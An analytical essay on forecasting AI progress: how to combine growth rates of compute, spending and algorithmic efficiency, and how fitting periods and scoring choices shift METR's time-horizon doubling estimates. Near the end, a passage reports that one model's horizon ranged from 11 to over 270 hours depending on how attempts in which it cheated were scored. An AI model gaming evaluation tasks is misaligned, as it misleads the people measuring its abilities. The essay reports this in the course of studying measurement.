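The distinction matters most for proposals to limit the size of training runs. Suppose a treaty caps them at 10²⁴ FLOP, and some capability now takes 10²⁶. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, developers could reach that capability under the cap in about four years. If it halves every 13 months, as in the estimate for compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, they would need about seven years, or longer without another advance as large as the switch to Transformers. Forethought concludes that a cap would work better than earlier estimates suggested. But Scher's median estimate for catch-up, which includes gains from better data and distillation, is 16-fold a year, and at that rate developers would need less than two years.

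In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that models how AI systems might speed up AI research, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) regard the usual formula, capability = algorithmic efficiency × compute, as wrong because it ignores scale. As an extreme alternative, they consider capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing until compute grows.

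They also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scales because compute was growing. Researchers would have had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more compute than anyone had, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. The historical rate at fixed compute would then underestimate future progress, and we can't estimate by how much using data from years when compute grew fourfold annually.

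## When can growth rates be multiplied together?

Forecasters often have no trend for the quantity they care about, so they build one from its parts, for example by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency. The arithmetic is simple, but it is hard to make sure that the parts multiply to give that quantity and that each gain is counted in only one of them.

### The addition rule

Suppose that X = A × B. Then ln X = ln A + ln B, so the growth rate of X is the sum of the growth rates of A and B. Each growth rate is ln 2 divided by a doubling time, and dividing every term by ln 2 gives

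1/T = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂.

The computation a company can buy is its spending times the computation it gets per dollar. If price-performance doubles every 30 months and spending doubles every 8, computation doubles 1/30 + 1/8 = 0.158 times a month, or once every 6.3 months. The yearly growth factors, 1.32 and 2.83, multiply to 3.7, which is the same rate. Averaging the two doubling times would give 19 months, which is too long, because the growth in spending alone would double computation every 8 months. If the doubling times of the product and one part are known, subtracting the part's doublings per month from the product's gives the rate for the other part.

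If a factor enters the product with an exponent, its growth rate is multiplied by that exponent. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model the output of AI research as computing resources to the power 0.2 times the number of researchers to the power 0.8. They derived the exponents from the share of research organisations' output that goes to pay. If computing resources double every two years and the number of researchers stays constant, research output doubles every ten years, which is about the rate they find for papers and patents. But growth in the number of researchers should make output grow faster than that, so the match isn't exact unless productivity fell.

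Multiplying growth rates requires more than a common unit. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) converts published trends into doublings per year, which add when the growth factors multiply. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time for image-recognition efficiency becomes 0.75 doublings a year, and the 280-fold fall in the price of GPT-3.5-level performance over about two years becomes 4.1. Lu calls the two "not directly comparable", because one concerns algorithms for a fixed vision task and the other the cost of using a language model.

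They can't be added either. Their sum, 4.85 doublings a year, isn't the growth rate of anything, and the price fall already includes whatever savings language models gained from better algorithms. Multiplying the units is a quick way to check whether two rates can be combined. Dollars times operations per dollar gives operations, but operations per trained image classifier times dollars per token doesn't give a quantity worth forecasting.

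Lu doesn't fully follow this caution. The paper's model needs the growth rate of computation per unit of energy, but one of its plotted curves uses the 0.75 doublings a year from Hernandez and Brown, who measured how many operations a fixed accuracy requires. In Lu's formula, ten years at that rate would leave 69% of a language model's avoidable prediction error, compared with about 18% at 4.1 doublings a year.

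### Training compute and budgets

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. It compared this with the 7-fold growth that Moore's law would have produced with a two-year doubling time. An earlier wording, quoted by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, gave doubling times of 3.5 months for AI and 18 months for Moore's law, and put growth under Moore's law at 12-fold.

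Either way, the comparison is between a product and one of its factors. OpenAI counted all the operations used to train one model, so its figure rises when developers buy more chips or run them for longer. Moore's law, even in its loose price-performance version, describes only how much computing a fixed budget buys. Most of the results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and the large results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. OpenAI acknowledged that the growth came mainly from researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

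If training compute doubled every 3.4 months and computation per dollar doubled every 18 months, then by the addition rule spending doubled every 1 / (1/3.4 − 1/18) = 4.2 months. If computation per dollar doubled every two years instead, spending doubled every 4.0 months. OpenAI later added data for 1959 to 2012, when training compute doubled about every two years. If computation per dollar doubled at the same pace, budgets barely grew over that period.

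Ryan Carey, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, saw that this limited the trend. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 forum post, reports his argument that computation per dollar was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than training compute, and that rising costs would stop even the largest companies within about two and a half years. On his figures, the largest project's cost would have risen roughly 90-fold to 230-fold in that time. Growth did slow. AlphaGo Zero, near the top of OpenAI's chart, used about 10²³ FLOP in October 2017. Grok 4, which Epoch AI has listed as the largest known training run, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and came out in July 2025, so compute doubled every seven or eight months between the two. If it had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run by July 2025 would have used about 30,000 times as much compute as Grok 4.

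Later studies used larger samples. Douglas and Verstyuk quote the results of a 2022 study by Sevilla and colleagues, which became the basis for Epoch AI's database.

| Estimate | Models | Period | Doubling time | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Well-known, compute-heavy results | 1959–2012 | 2 years | 1.4 |
| OpenAI | Same, 15 systems | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Milestone models | 1952–2010 | 18 months | 1.6 |
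| Sevilla and colleagues | Same | 2010–2022 | 6 months | 4 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale models | Late 2015–2022 | 10 months | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Notable models | Since 2010 | 5.6 months | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5 |

OpenAI's doubling-time estimate of 3.4 months is shorter than the 6 months from Sevilla and colleagues partly because OpenAI picked famous systems that had used a lot of compute for their time. Its chart ends with two of the most extreme, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. The period OpenAI covered also shortened its estimate, because those years included a one-time move from a couple of GPUs to hundreds.

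The 10-month figure describes a separate group of models that started 100 to 1,000 times above the existing trend, so they could grow more slowly and still lead for years. The two trends couldn't both last, however, because ordinary models can't overtake the largest ones. A trend that doubles every 6 months gains 0.8 doublings a year on one that doubles every 10 months, so the ordinary models would have caught up with the largest ones between about 2024 and 2028.

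A sampling rule can also change the growth rate directly. Epoch AI defines frontier models as those in the top five by training compute when they were released, and large-scale models as those above 10²³ FLOP. Suppose models' training compute is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP in one year, and from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP two years later. Compute has grown tenfold across the range, but the geometric average for models above 10²³ FLOP has grown only about threefold, from 10^23.5 to 10²⁴. The top-five rule avoids this because its threshold rises with the frontier.

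For recent years, the choice of which models to include makes less difference to the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year for notable models, frontier models, the top language models and the top models within leading companies.

### Two ways to split the same growth

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, also breaks down the growth in training compute. Training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and AI chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth in compute, close to the measured 5-fold, with about three quarters of the growth coming from spending. The match is less exact than it looks, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that training costs had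 grown only 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Combined with a 30-month doubling in price-performance, that implies 3.2-fold annual growth in training compute, or 4.1-fold at the top of the interval. Shorter number formats may explain part of the gap.

Cheaper hardware matters far more in computing as a whole. Douglas and Verstyuk estimated the total computing power installed in the US from spending, price and depreciation, and found that its growth came almost entirely from falling prices. They assumed that AI research used a constant share of this total, but doubt that this was true in recent years. A rough indicator of AI's share is the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, which rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. If AI's share rose that fast while total computing power doubled every two years, the computing power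 available for AI would have doubled about every 17 months.

Training compute can also be split into the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Epoch AI attributes 40% to 48% of the growth to more chips, depending on whether the sample is the top ten models or the top five. In another analysis, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training, and estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If compute grows 5-fold a year, a third of that growth would be a factor of 1.7, while a factor of 1.4 is only about a fifth. The two estimates may differ because training time grew faster before 2020.

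The two splits describe the same growth, so a forecaster shouldn't mix them without checking how the costs are defined. If a company trains for six months instead of three on a $100 million machine, compute doubles but the purchase price stays the same. Someone using purchase prices therefore has to include training time as a separate factor. The amortized cost, the part of the machine's value that the run uses up, also doubles, so someone using amortized costs has already counted the extra time.

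Splitting a trend is useful because its parts have different limits. Epoch AI expects training runs longer than about nine months to be poor value, and expects frontier models to reach that length around 2027. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, yearly growth would fall from 5-fold to 3.6-fold, a doubling every six and a half months.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. With training compute growing 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, doubling about every three months. With Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year for efficiency, it grows 50-fold a year.

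Nearly all the uncertainty in the growth of effective compute comes from efficiency, so measuring training compute more precisely would hardly reduce it. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of training compute is 4 to 6 times a year, while Ho's 80% interval for efficiency is 2 to 50 times. If the errors are independent, the 80% interval for effective compute is about 10 to 250 times a year.

The second factor is also usually a residual, meaning whatever improvement is left after subtracting the effect of compute. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge objects to calling this residual "algorithmic progress". Any error in the compute figures therefore changes the residual. Suppose performance has improved as much as it would have with 15 times more compute. If one dataset shows 5-fold growth in compute, the residual is 3-fold, and if another shows 3-fold growth, the residual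 is 5-fold. Each dataset gives the correct product of 15-fold, but multiplying compute growth from the first by the residual from the second gives 25-fold, and the reverse gives 9-fold.

The same logic was behind a disagreement about OpenAI's *On AI and Compute*, which uses the formula capability = compute × algorithms. Carey's colleague Ben Garfinkel reasoned that if recent systems had used far more compute than people thought, their algorithms must have been less effective than people thought, since the systems' abilities hadn't changed. The post's author replied that nobody could measure those abilities precisely, so the estimate of capability could rise instead. The formula alone can't settle this, because a higher estimate of compute requires only that the estimate for capability or algorithms change too.

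Even for algorithms that save the same proportion of compute at every scale, the product can go wrong in three ways.

### One gain under two headings

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate of about 4-fold progress a year includes gains that others count as growth in compute. In one of his examples, a company runs its chips at 60% of peak speed, then buys more chips, and the figure drops to 40% because the larger cluster spends more time passing data around. Engineers then bring it back to 60%, which looks like a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain.

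Suppose the company had doubled its chips. Its computation would also have doubled, because the engineers' 1.5-fold improvement only reversed an earlier loss (2 × 0.67 × 1.5 ≈ 2). Multiplying 2 by 1.5 gives a 3-fold gain because it counts the improvement but leaves out the loss.

Published data suggest that such work has mostly offset losses. A commenter on Byrnes's post, with a language model's help, compiled figures for five large training efforts from 2019 to 2025. The efforts used between 30% and 55% of peak speed, with no steady rise. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so a developer at 39%, the most recent figure on the list, could improve by at most a factor of 2.6.

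Byrnes's other example is a new chip that handles a shorter number format efficiently and software that makes training work in that format, which together cut cost 1.3-fold. If the hardware series uses the chip's speed in the new format, it already includes this gain, and counting it again under algorithms gives an apparent 1.7-fold fall. Epoch AI's current series leaves out most of the gain from switching format, so with that series the 1.3 should be counted elsewhere.

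Amodei's wording supports Byrnes's suspicion. He cites an older estimate of 1.68-fold a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving, and notes that it leaves out efficiency and hardware. He then guesses that the figure today is about 4-fold a year. If that guess includes cheaper hardware, multiplying it by Epoch AI's 1.49 would overstate progress per dollar by a factor of about 7 over five years.

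### Gains that overlap

Improvements made together can produce a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the four newer Transformer components together gave a 1.33-fold gain, while the product of their separate gains was 3.55-fold. For the whole path from an LSTM to the modern Transformer, the measured gain was 7.9-fold, while the product was 21.7-fold.

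Both products are too high by a factor of about 2.7, so the overlap seems to lie almost entirely among the four newer components. The size of the overlap is uncertain, though. These measured gains come from trend lines fitted across many network sizes, while individual training runs give gains of 2.7-fold for the four components and 5.9-fold for the whole path, both also below the corresponding products.

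Removing one part from a system designed around it reduces performance by more than the part originally added. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, which might run worse than the original Model T because its other parts don't suit the engine. If two changes work only as a pair and together halve the compute needed, removing either one loses the whole gain. Each change then seems to give a 2-fold gain, and multiplying the two gives 4-fold, twice the true figure.

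Multiplying separately measured gains can also underestimate the total. If two changes fix the same fault, removing either one doesn't increase the compute needed, because the other still works. Each change seems to contribute nothing, although removing both would double the compute needed. To avoid both errors, researchers have to measure the gains in sequence, multiplying the gain from the first change by the gain from the second once the first is in place.

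Some recent advances may be impossible to credit separately. For example, developers now train models by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Another commenter on Byrnes's post noted that the tasks would be useless without this training method, so it is hard to say whether better data or better algorithms contributed more. If the method and the tasks together produced a 10-fold gain, crediting each with the full gain and multiplying would give 100-fold.

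Gundlach and colleagues scaled down the gains from newer components to match the combined measurement. But to get their 76-fold total for small systems, they also multiplied by three estimates from other studies, and nobody has measured all of these gains together.

### The larger model behind a small one

The third error is to leave out compute that a developer used earlier. Suppose a company trains a small model with 10²³ FLOP on text generated by a large model that took 10²⁵, and the small model performs as well as an older model that took 10²⁴. The compute needed has fallen tenfold if we count only the small model's training, but has risen about tenfold if we include the large model's. If the company trains ten such small models on the large model's text, the total comes to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP per small model, slightly more than the older model took.

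The lower figure is right for someone who can freely use the large model's output. But a forecaster who multiplies growth in frontier compute by this kind of efficiency gain counts the large model twice, once in the compute trend and again in the small model's apparent efficiency.

Byrnes gives a hypothetical example in which one person trains a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on the output of Claude Opus 3.5, and another person reaches the same scores with 40 billion parameters by using the stronger Opus 4.5. The second model would be about 2.5 times cheaper to run. Opus 4.5 was probably stronger partly because it was trained with more compute, so this saving isn't independent of the compute trend either.

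### Splitting a 600-fold fall in cost

Byrnes's account of nanochat, the small model that matches GPT-2, shows how much of a product of growth rates can be guesswork. The total 600-fold fall in training cost is fairly well measured. Training GPT-2 took 32 of Google's TPU chips for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, and training nanochat takes eight H100 chips about three hours. Over seven years, the cost halved every nine months on average.

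| Part | Factor | Halving time of cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 | 32 months | A general trend of 30% a year, extended over seven years |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | 36 months | Guess, informed by small experiments |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 | 64 months | Guess |
| Better data | 8 | 28 months | Guess |
| All | 600 | 9 months | Reported costs |

The halving times combine as the addition rule requires, but so would the halving times of any four factors that multiply to 600. The reported figures directly support only one split, into two factors. The number of chip-hours fell 224-fold, from 5,376 to 24, and the price of a chip-hour fell 2.6-fold, from $8 to about $3.

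The hardware factor has the best support of the four because it comes from measured prices, though not the prices of these two machines. A factor of 6 implies that an H100 did about 2.3 times as much work per hour as the older chip, but Byrnes doesn't check this. If hardware improved at Epoch AI's recent rate of 1.49-fold a year for all seven years, the hardware factor would be 16, and everything else would account for a factor of 37 instead of 100.

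The guesses have less evidence behind them. Byrnes first estimated that better learning algorithms had given the field a 3–5-fold total gain since 2018, then raised this to about 10-fold in a later version of the post, after readers listed techniques he had left out. He gets to 10 by multiplying separate gains without testing whether they overlap, and he assumes that nanochat benefits from about half of the total. His estimate of a 2.5-fold gain from better use of the hardware is also higher than the commenter's figures for large training runs suggest, though a small project in 2019 may have wasted more of its hardware's capacity.

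Patel and Han's experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* is the closest thing to a check. It compared GPT-2's design with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, and a collection of web pages linked from Reddit, much like GPT-2's training text, with a far larger and more carefully filtered one. The separate gains, 12-fold from the data and 3.7-fold from the training recipe, multiply to 44, close to Byrnes's 8 × 5 = 40. But the paper reports a yearly gain of 1.57-fold for changing both, which makes only about 15-fold over six years. The two figures may not be calculated in quite the same way. If the lower one is right, Byrnes's other two factors would bring the total to only 225, leaving a factor of 2.7 unexplained.

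Measuring the split properly would require starting with GPT-2's recipe and data on current chips, then changing one thing at a time until the result was nanochat. The factors would then multiply to the true total, though their sizes would depend on the order of the changes. Better data might give a 12-fold saving if it came first and a much smaller one if it came after the new recipe.

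## How much does the fitted period change the answer?

A doubling time depends on where the fit starts and ends, even when the metric and the data stay the same. One team has published rates for the time horizon of AI models using three different start dates, and they show how large the effect can be.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can work alone for two hours. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

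The test suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score all of them. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no such times, it uses an expert's estimate. Each model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

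Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 0.86, the model succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. METR then fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against release date for the models that set a record. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

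### Three start dates

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Without the shortest tasks, the growth rate since 2023 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period, so there was little sign of a change. In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models, based on a larger set of tasks. It kept the old estimates for models released before 2023.

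| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. A year later, the leading model's horizon would be 19 hours at the first rate, 37 hours at the second and 93 hours at the third.

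The faster rate since 2024 could partly come from measuring task difficulty by human completion time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through this easy range between 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour. A fit that starts in 2023 or 2024 includes that range and may be too steep.

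This can't be the whole explanation, because growth stayed fast after the models had left the easy stretch. METR (2026) noted in January that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since its paper, which is a doubling every 3.5 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January estimates, finds a similar rate both for 2024–2025 and for 2025 alone. The post still predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that companies have been rapidly increasing the compute they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that they can't keep up the pace once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of their total compute.

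The next record was too uncertain to show which rate was right. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the leading horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low. But Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Starting from 320 minutes, the three rates in the table predict 7, 8 and 10 hours for that date. METR's estimate is closest to the fastest rate's prediction, but its 95% interval, 5.3 to 66 hours, includes all three.

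Adding new models has barely changed the longer fits. On his website, Poleg lists METR's doubling times, based on results up to April 2026, as about 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023.

### Errors at the end of the series

The choice of tasks also changed the slope. When METR updated its task suite, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 from 2023 fell by 35% and 57%, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early values and raising the later ones made the line steeper, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different quantities.

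The confidence intervals don't account for the choice of period. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. METR calculated it by randomly resampling tasks and attempts, so it reflects how the estimate would vary with other tasks, but not with other models or another start date.

An error in the newest horizons changes the doubling time more when the fitted period is short. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that its fitting procedure had mistakenly penalised steep curves. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Suppose horizons double every 89 days and a correction lowers only the last one by 20%, about a third of a doubling. The doubling time calculated from the first and last models rises to 93 days if they are two years apart, and to 105 days if they are six months apart.

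The newest models are also the hardest to measure, because they can do most of the tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and no task was longer than 30 hours. *how to game the metr plot*, a critical post about the 2025 results, counts just 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where that year's best models fell. METR now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

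The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much a few tasks can matter. In its March post, METR recalculated it in several ways:

| Calculation | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| With an estimated correction for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |

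More successes can shorten the horizon because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. The private-task result is lower because Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a handful of public tasks about optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

Analysts must also choose a success rate. The 2025 paper found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at a similar rate. The two have the same doubling time if the ratio between them stays constant, but for recent models that ratio depends heavily on the method. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%, so the choice of curve alone could make the two seem to grow at different rates.

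Errors that change every model's horizon by the same proportion don't change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human times included. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people remains untested. If it did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true horizon would have grown faster than METR's figures show.

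Scoring can change the answer more than the fitted period does. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. The gap between 11 and 270 hours is 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the 89-day rate. A trend that ends with this model could therefore show a slowdown or a sharp acceleration.

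### Other tasks, other rates

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete. It first estimated a doubling time of 8 months and later 4.7 months, or yearly growth of 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold. METR's estimate for the period since 2023 is 4.3 months. The similar estimates are weak evidence for either number because the tasks are different. But growth has sped up in both series, which makes it less likely that METR's choice of tasks produced the acceleration. The two series aren't fully independent, though, because both cover models from the same few companies.

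Other subjects give a similar range of doubling times. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) found doubling times of 2 to 6 months for science questions, mathematics contests and software, with time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes.

METR replaced its suite again in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results for public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgement. For example, METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the designs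 useful. A trend line that joins horizons from the old and new suites would mix progress with a change in the tasks.

Newsroom America also writes that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four months is roughly the rate since 2024. A reader who took four months as the rate since 2019 would conclude that doubling had not sped up.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that none of these rates describes real work. He cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This is a useful warning about the metric, since METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. It is weaker evidence about the growth rate, because four months is shorter than a 131-day doubling time.

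### Transistor density in waves

The start and end dates matter most when growth comes in bursts. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) fitted a series of S-shaped waves to transistor density on Intel's chips from 1959 to 2013. In each wave, density grew at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three years.

Suppose each wave consists of tenfold growth at a steady rate over six years, followed by three years with no growth. The doubling time calculated from the first and last years of a period then depends on the period's length and where in the wave it starts.

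| Period | Total growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Six years, all growth | 10-fold | 22 months |
| Six years, starting with a pause | 3.2-fold | 43 months |
| Nine years, any start | 10-fold | 33 months |
| Twelve years, starting with growth | 32-fold | 29 months |
| Twelve years, starting with a pause | 10-fold | 43 months |

Only the nine-year period gives the same answer wherever it starts, because it always covers one whole wave. The twelve-year periods are longer but less reliable, since one covers an extra half-wave of growth and the other an extra pause. A forecaster who thinks density grows in waves should average over whole waves for a long forecast. For a forecast of the next three years, whether a wave has just started or just ended matters more.

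The waves may not be real, though. Each S-shaped wave needs three numbers (its height, midpoint and duration), and 54 years can hold six nine-year waves, so the model has about 18 numbers to adjust, while a straight line on a logarithmic chart has two. The waves will therefore always fit the past better, and they would also fit the jumps that Tuomi found in Intel's transistor counts. A fairer test would be to fit both models to the data up to, say, 2000 and compare their predictions for later years.

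### Exponential or faster

The choice of period also matters, on a larger scale, in the dispute over whether the price-performance of computing has grown exponentially or, as Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns implies, faster than exponentially. The long record seems to support Kurzweil, since operations per dollar doubled about twice as fast between 1990 and 2010 as computing performance did on average over the century and a half that Nordhaus studied.

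But one break in an otherwise steady trend, such as the one Nordhaus found around the Second World War, would produce the same contrast. If growth was slow before the break and faster but steady after it, a smooth accelerating curve would fit the whole record better than a single straight line. If growth had kept accelerating after the break, doubling times should have kept shrinking, but for ordinary processors they have lengthened sharply since 2005.

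Kurzweil argues that each computing technology improves along an S-shaped curve, and that a new technology takes over when the old one has little room left to improve. Recent data on one kind of chip may therefore show only the end of its curve. For example, suppose an old technology's price-performance doubled every two years for ten years, from 1 to 32, and now doubles every ten years. A new technology now starts at 4 and doubles every 18 months. For the next five years the old technology is still the better buy, so the best available price-performance doubles only every ten years. The new technology then overtakes it, and over the following five years the best available price-performance doubles about every 19 months.

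A forecaster who fitted only the slow five years would have missed the recovery, but the slowdown alone wouldn't have shown that a successor was coming. Predicting the recovery required knowing about the new technology and its growth rate, much as people who followed GPUs could see them improving while ordinary processors stalled. Users whose software can't run on GPUs got no recovery.

For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted their time horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. On a hyperbola, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, because the data show no slowdown yet. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

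That comparison predates most of the fast growth of 2025. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum discussion, includes an argument that growth faster than exponential is plausible. The argument depends on how quickly a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If success falls no faster for models than for people, there is no task length at which models start to fall behind, and the horizon has no upper limit. The trend towards this point became statistically significant across companies only when Claude Opus 4.5 was added. This result is fragile because it depends on the newest model, and METR's alternative methods change the newest estimates most.

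### Testing for a change in slope

Comparing the 196-day doubling time since 2019 with the 89 days since 2024 is not a test, because the recent models are in both fits. A better method is to fit one line that can bend at a date s:

ln N = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − s)

The growth rate is b before the date s and b + c after it, so it changed at s only if c differs from zero. Suppose b is 1.0 a year and c is 0.5 a year, and the standard error of c is 0.2. The doubling time then falls from 8.3 months to 5.5 months, and c is 2.5 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would accept as evidence of a change.

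They should accept it only if they chose s before looking at the data, for example because a new kind of chip went on sale that year. If they tried ten dates and reported the best, a 5% risk of a false alarm at each date would give about a 40% chance of at least one, assuming the tests were independent. Tests at neighbouring dates share much of the same data, so the true risk is lower, but still well above 5%.

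Researchers can use a simulation to correct for having searched for the strongest break. They generate thousands of artificial series with a constant growth rate and the same scatter as the real one, find the strongest break in each, and count how often it is at least as strong as the break in the real series. If 15% of the artificial series contain such a break, a real break of 2.5 standard errors is weak evidence. The artificial series should also copy the way deviations persist from year to year. Suppose a quantity grows at 0.35 a year, a doubling time of two years, and its yearly changes vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2. The average growth rates over two successive four-year periods can differ by 0.28. One period could show a doubling time of 40 months and the next 17, although the underlying growth rate had not changed.

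New data test a trend best, because nobody can choose the break to suit them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports such a test for a different metric, the time horizon of models that answer without writing out their reasoning. The researchers had fitted a trend to models from 2019 to April 2026, and their median forecast was that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, already reaches roughly 15 to 40 minutes. This counts against the long-run trend, but it is only one model, and it came close to the limit of what their tasks can measure.

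The most prominent claim of a change in slope comes from METR's recent study of Anthropic. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models on an index of many benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If METR picked October 2025 because growth looked faster afterwards, that interval is too narrow. The choice of earlier period also matters. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

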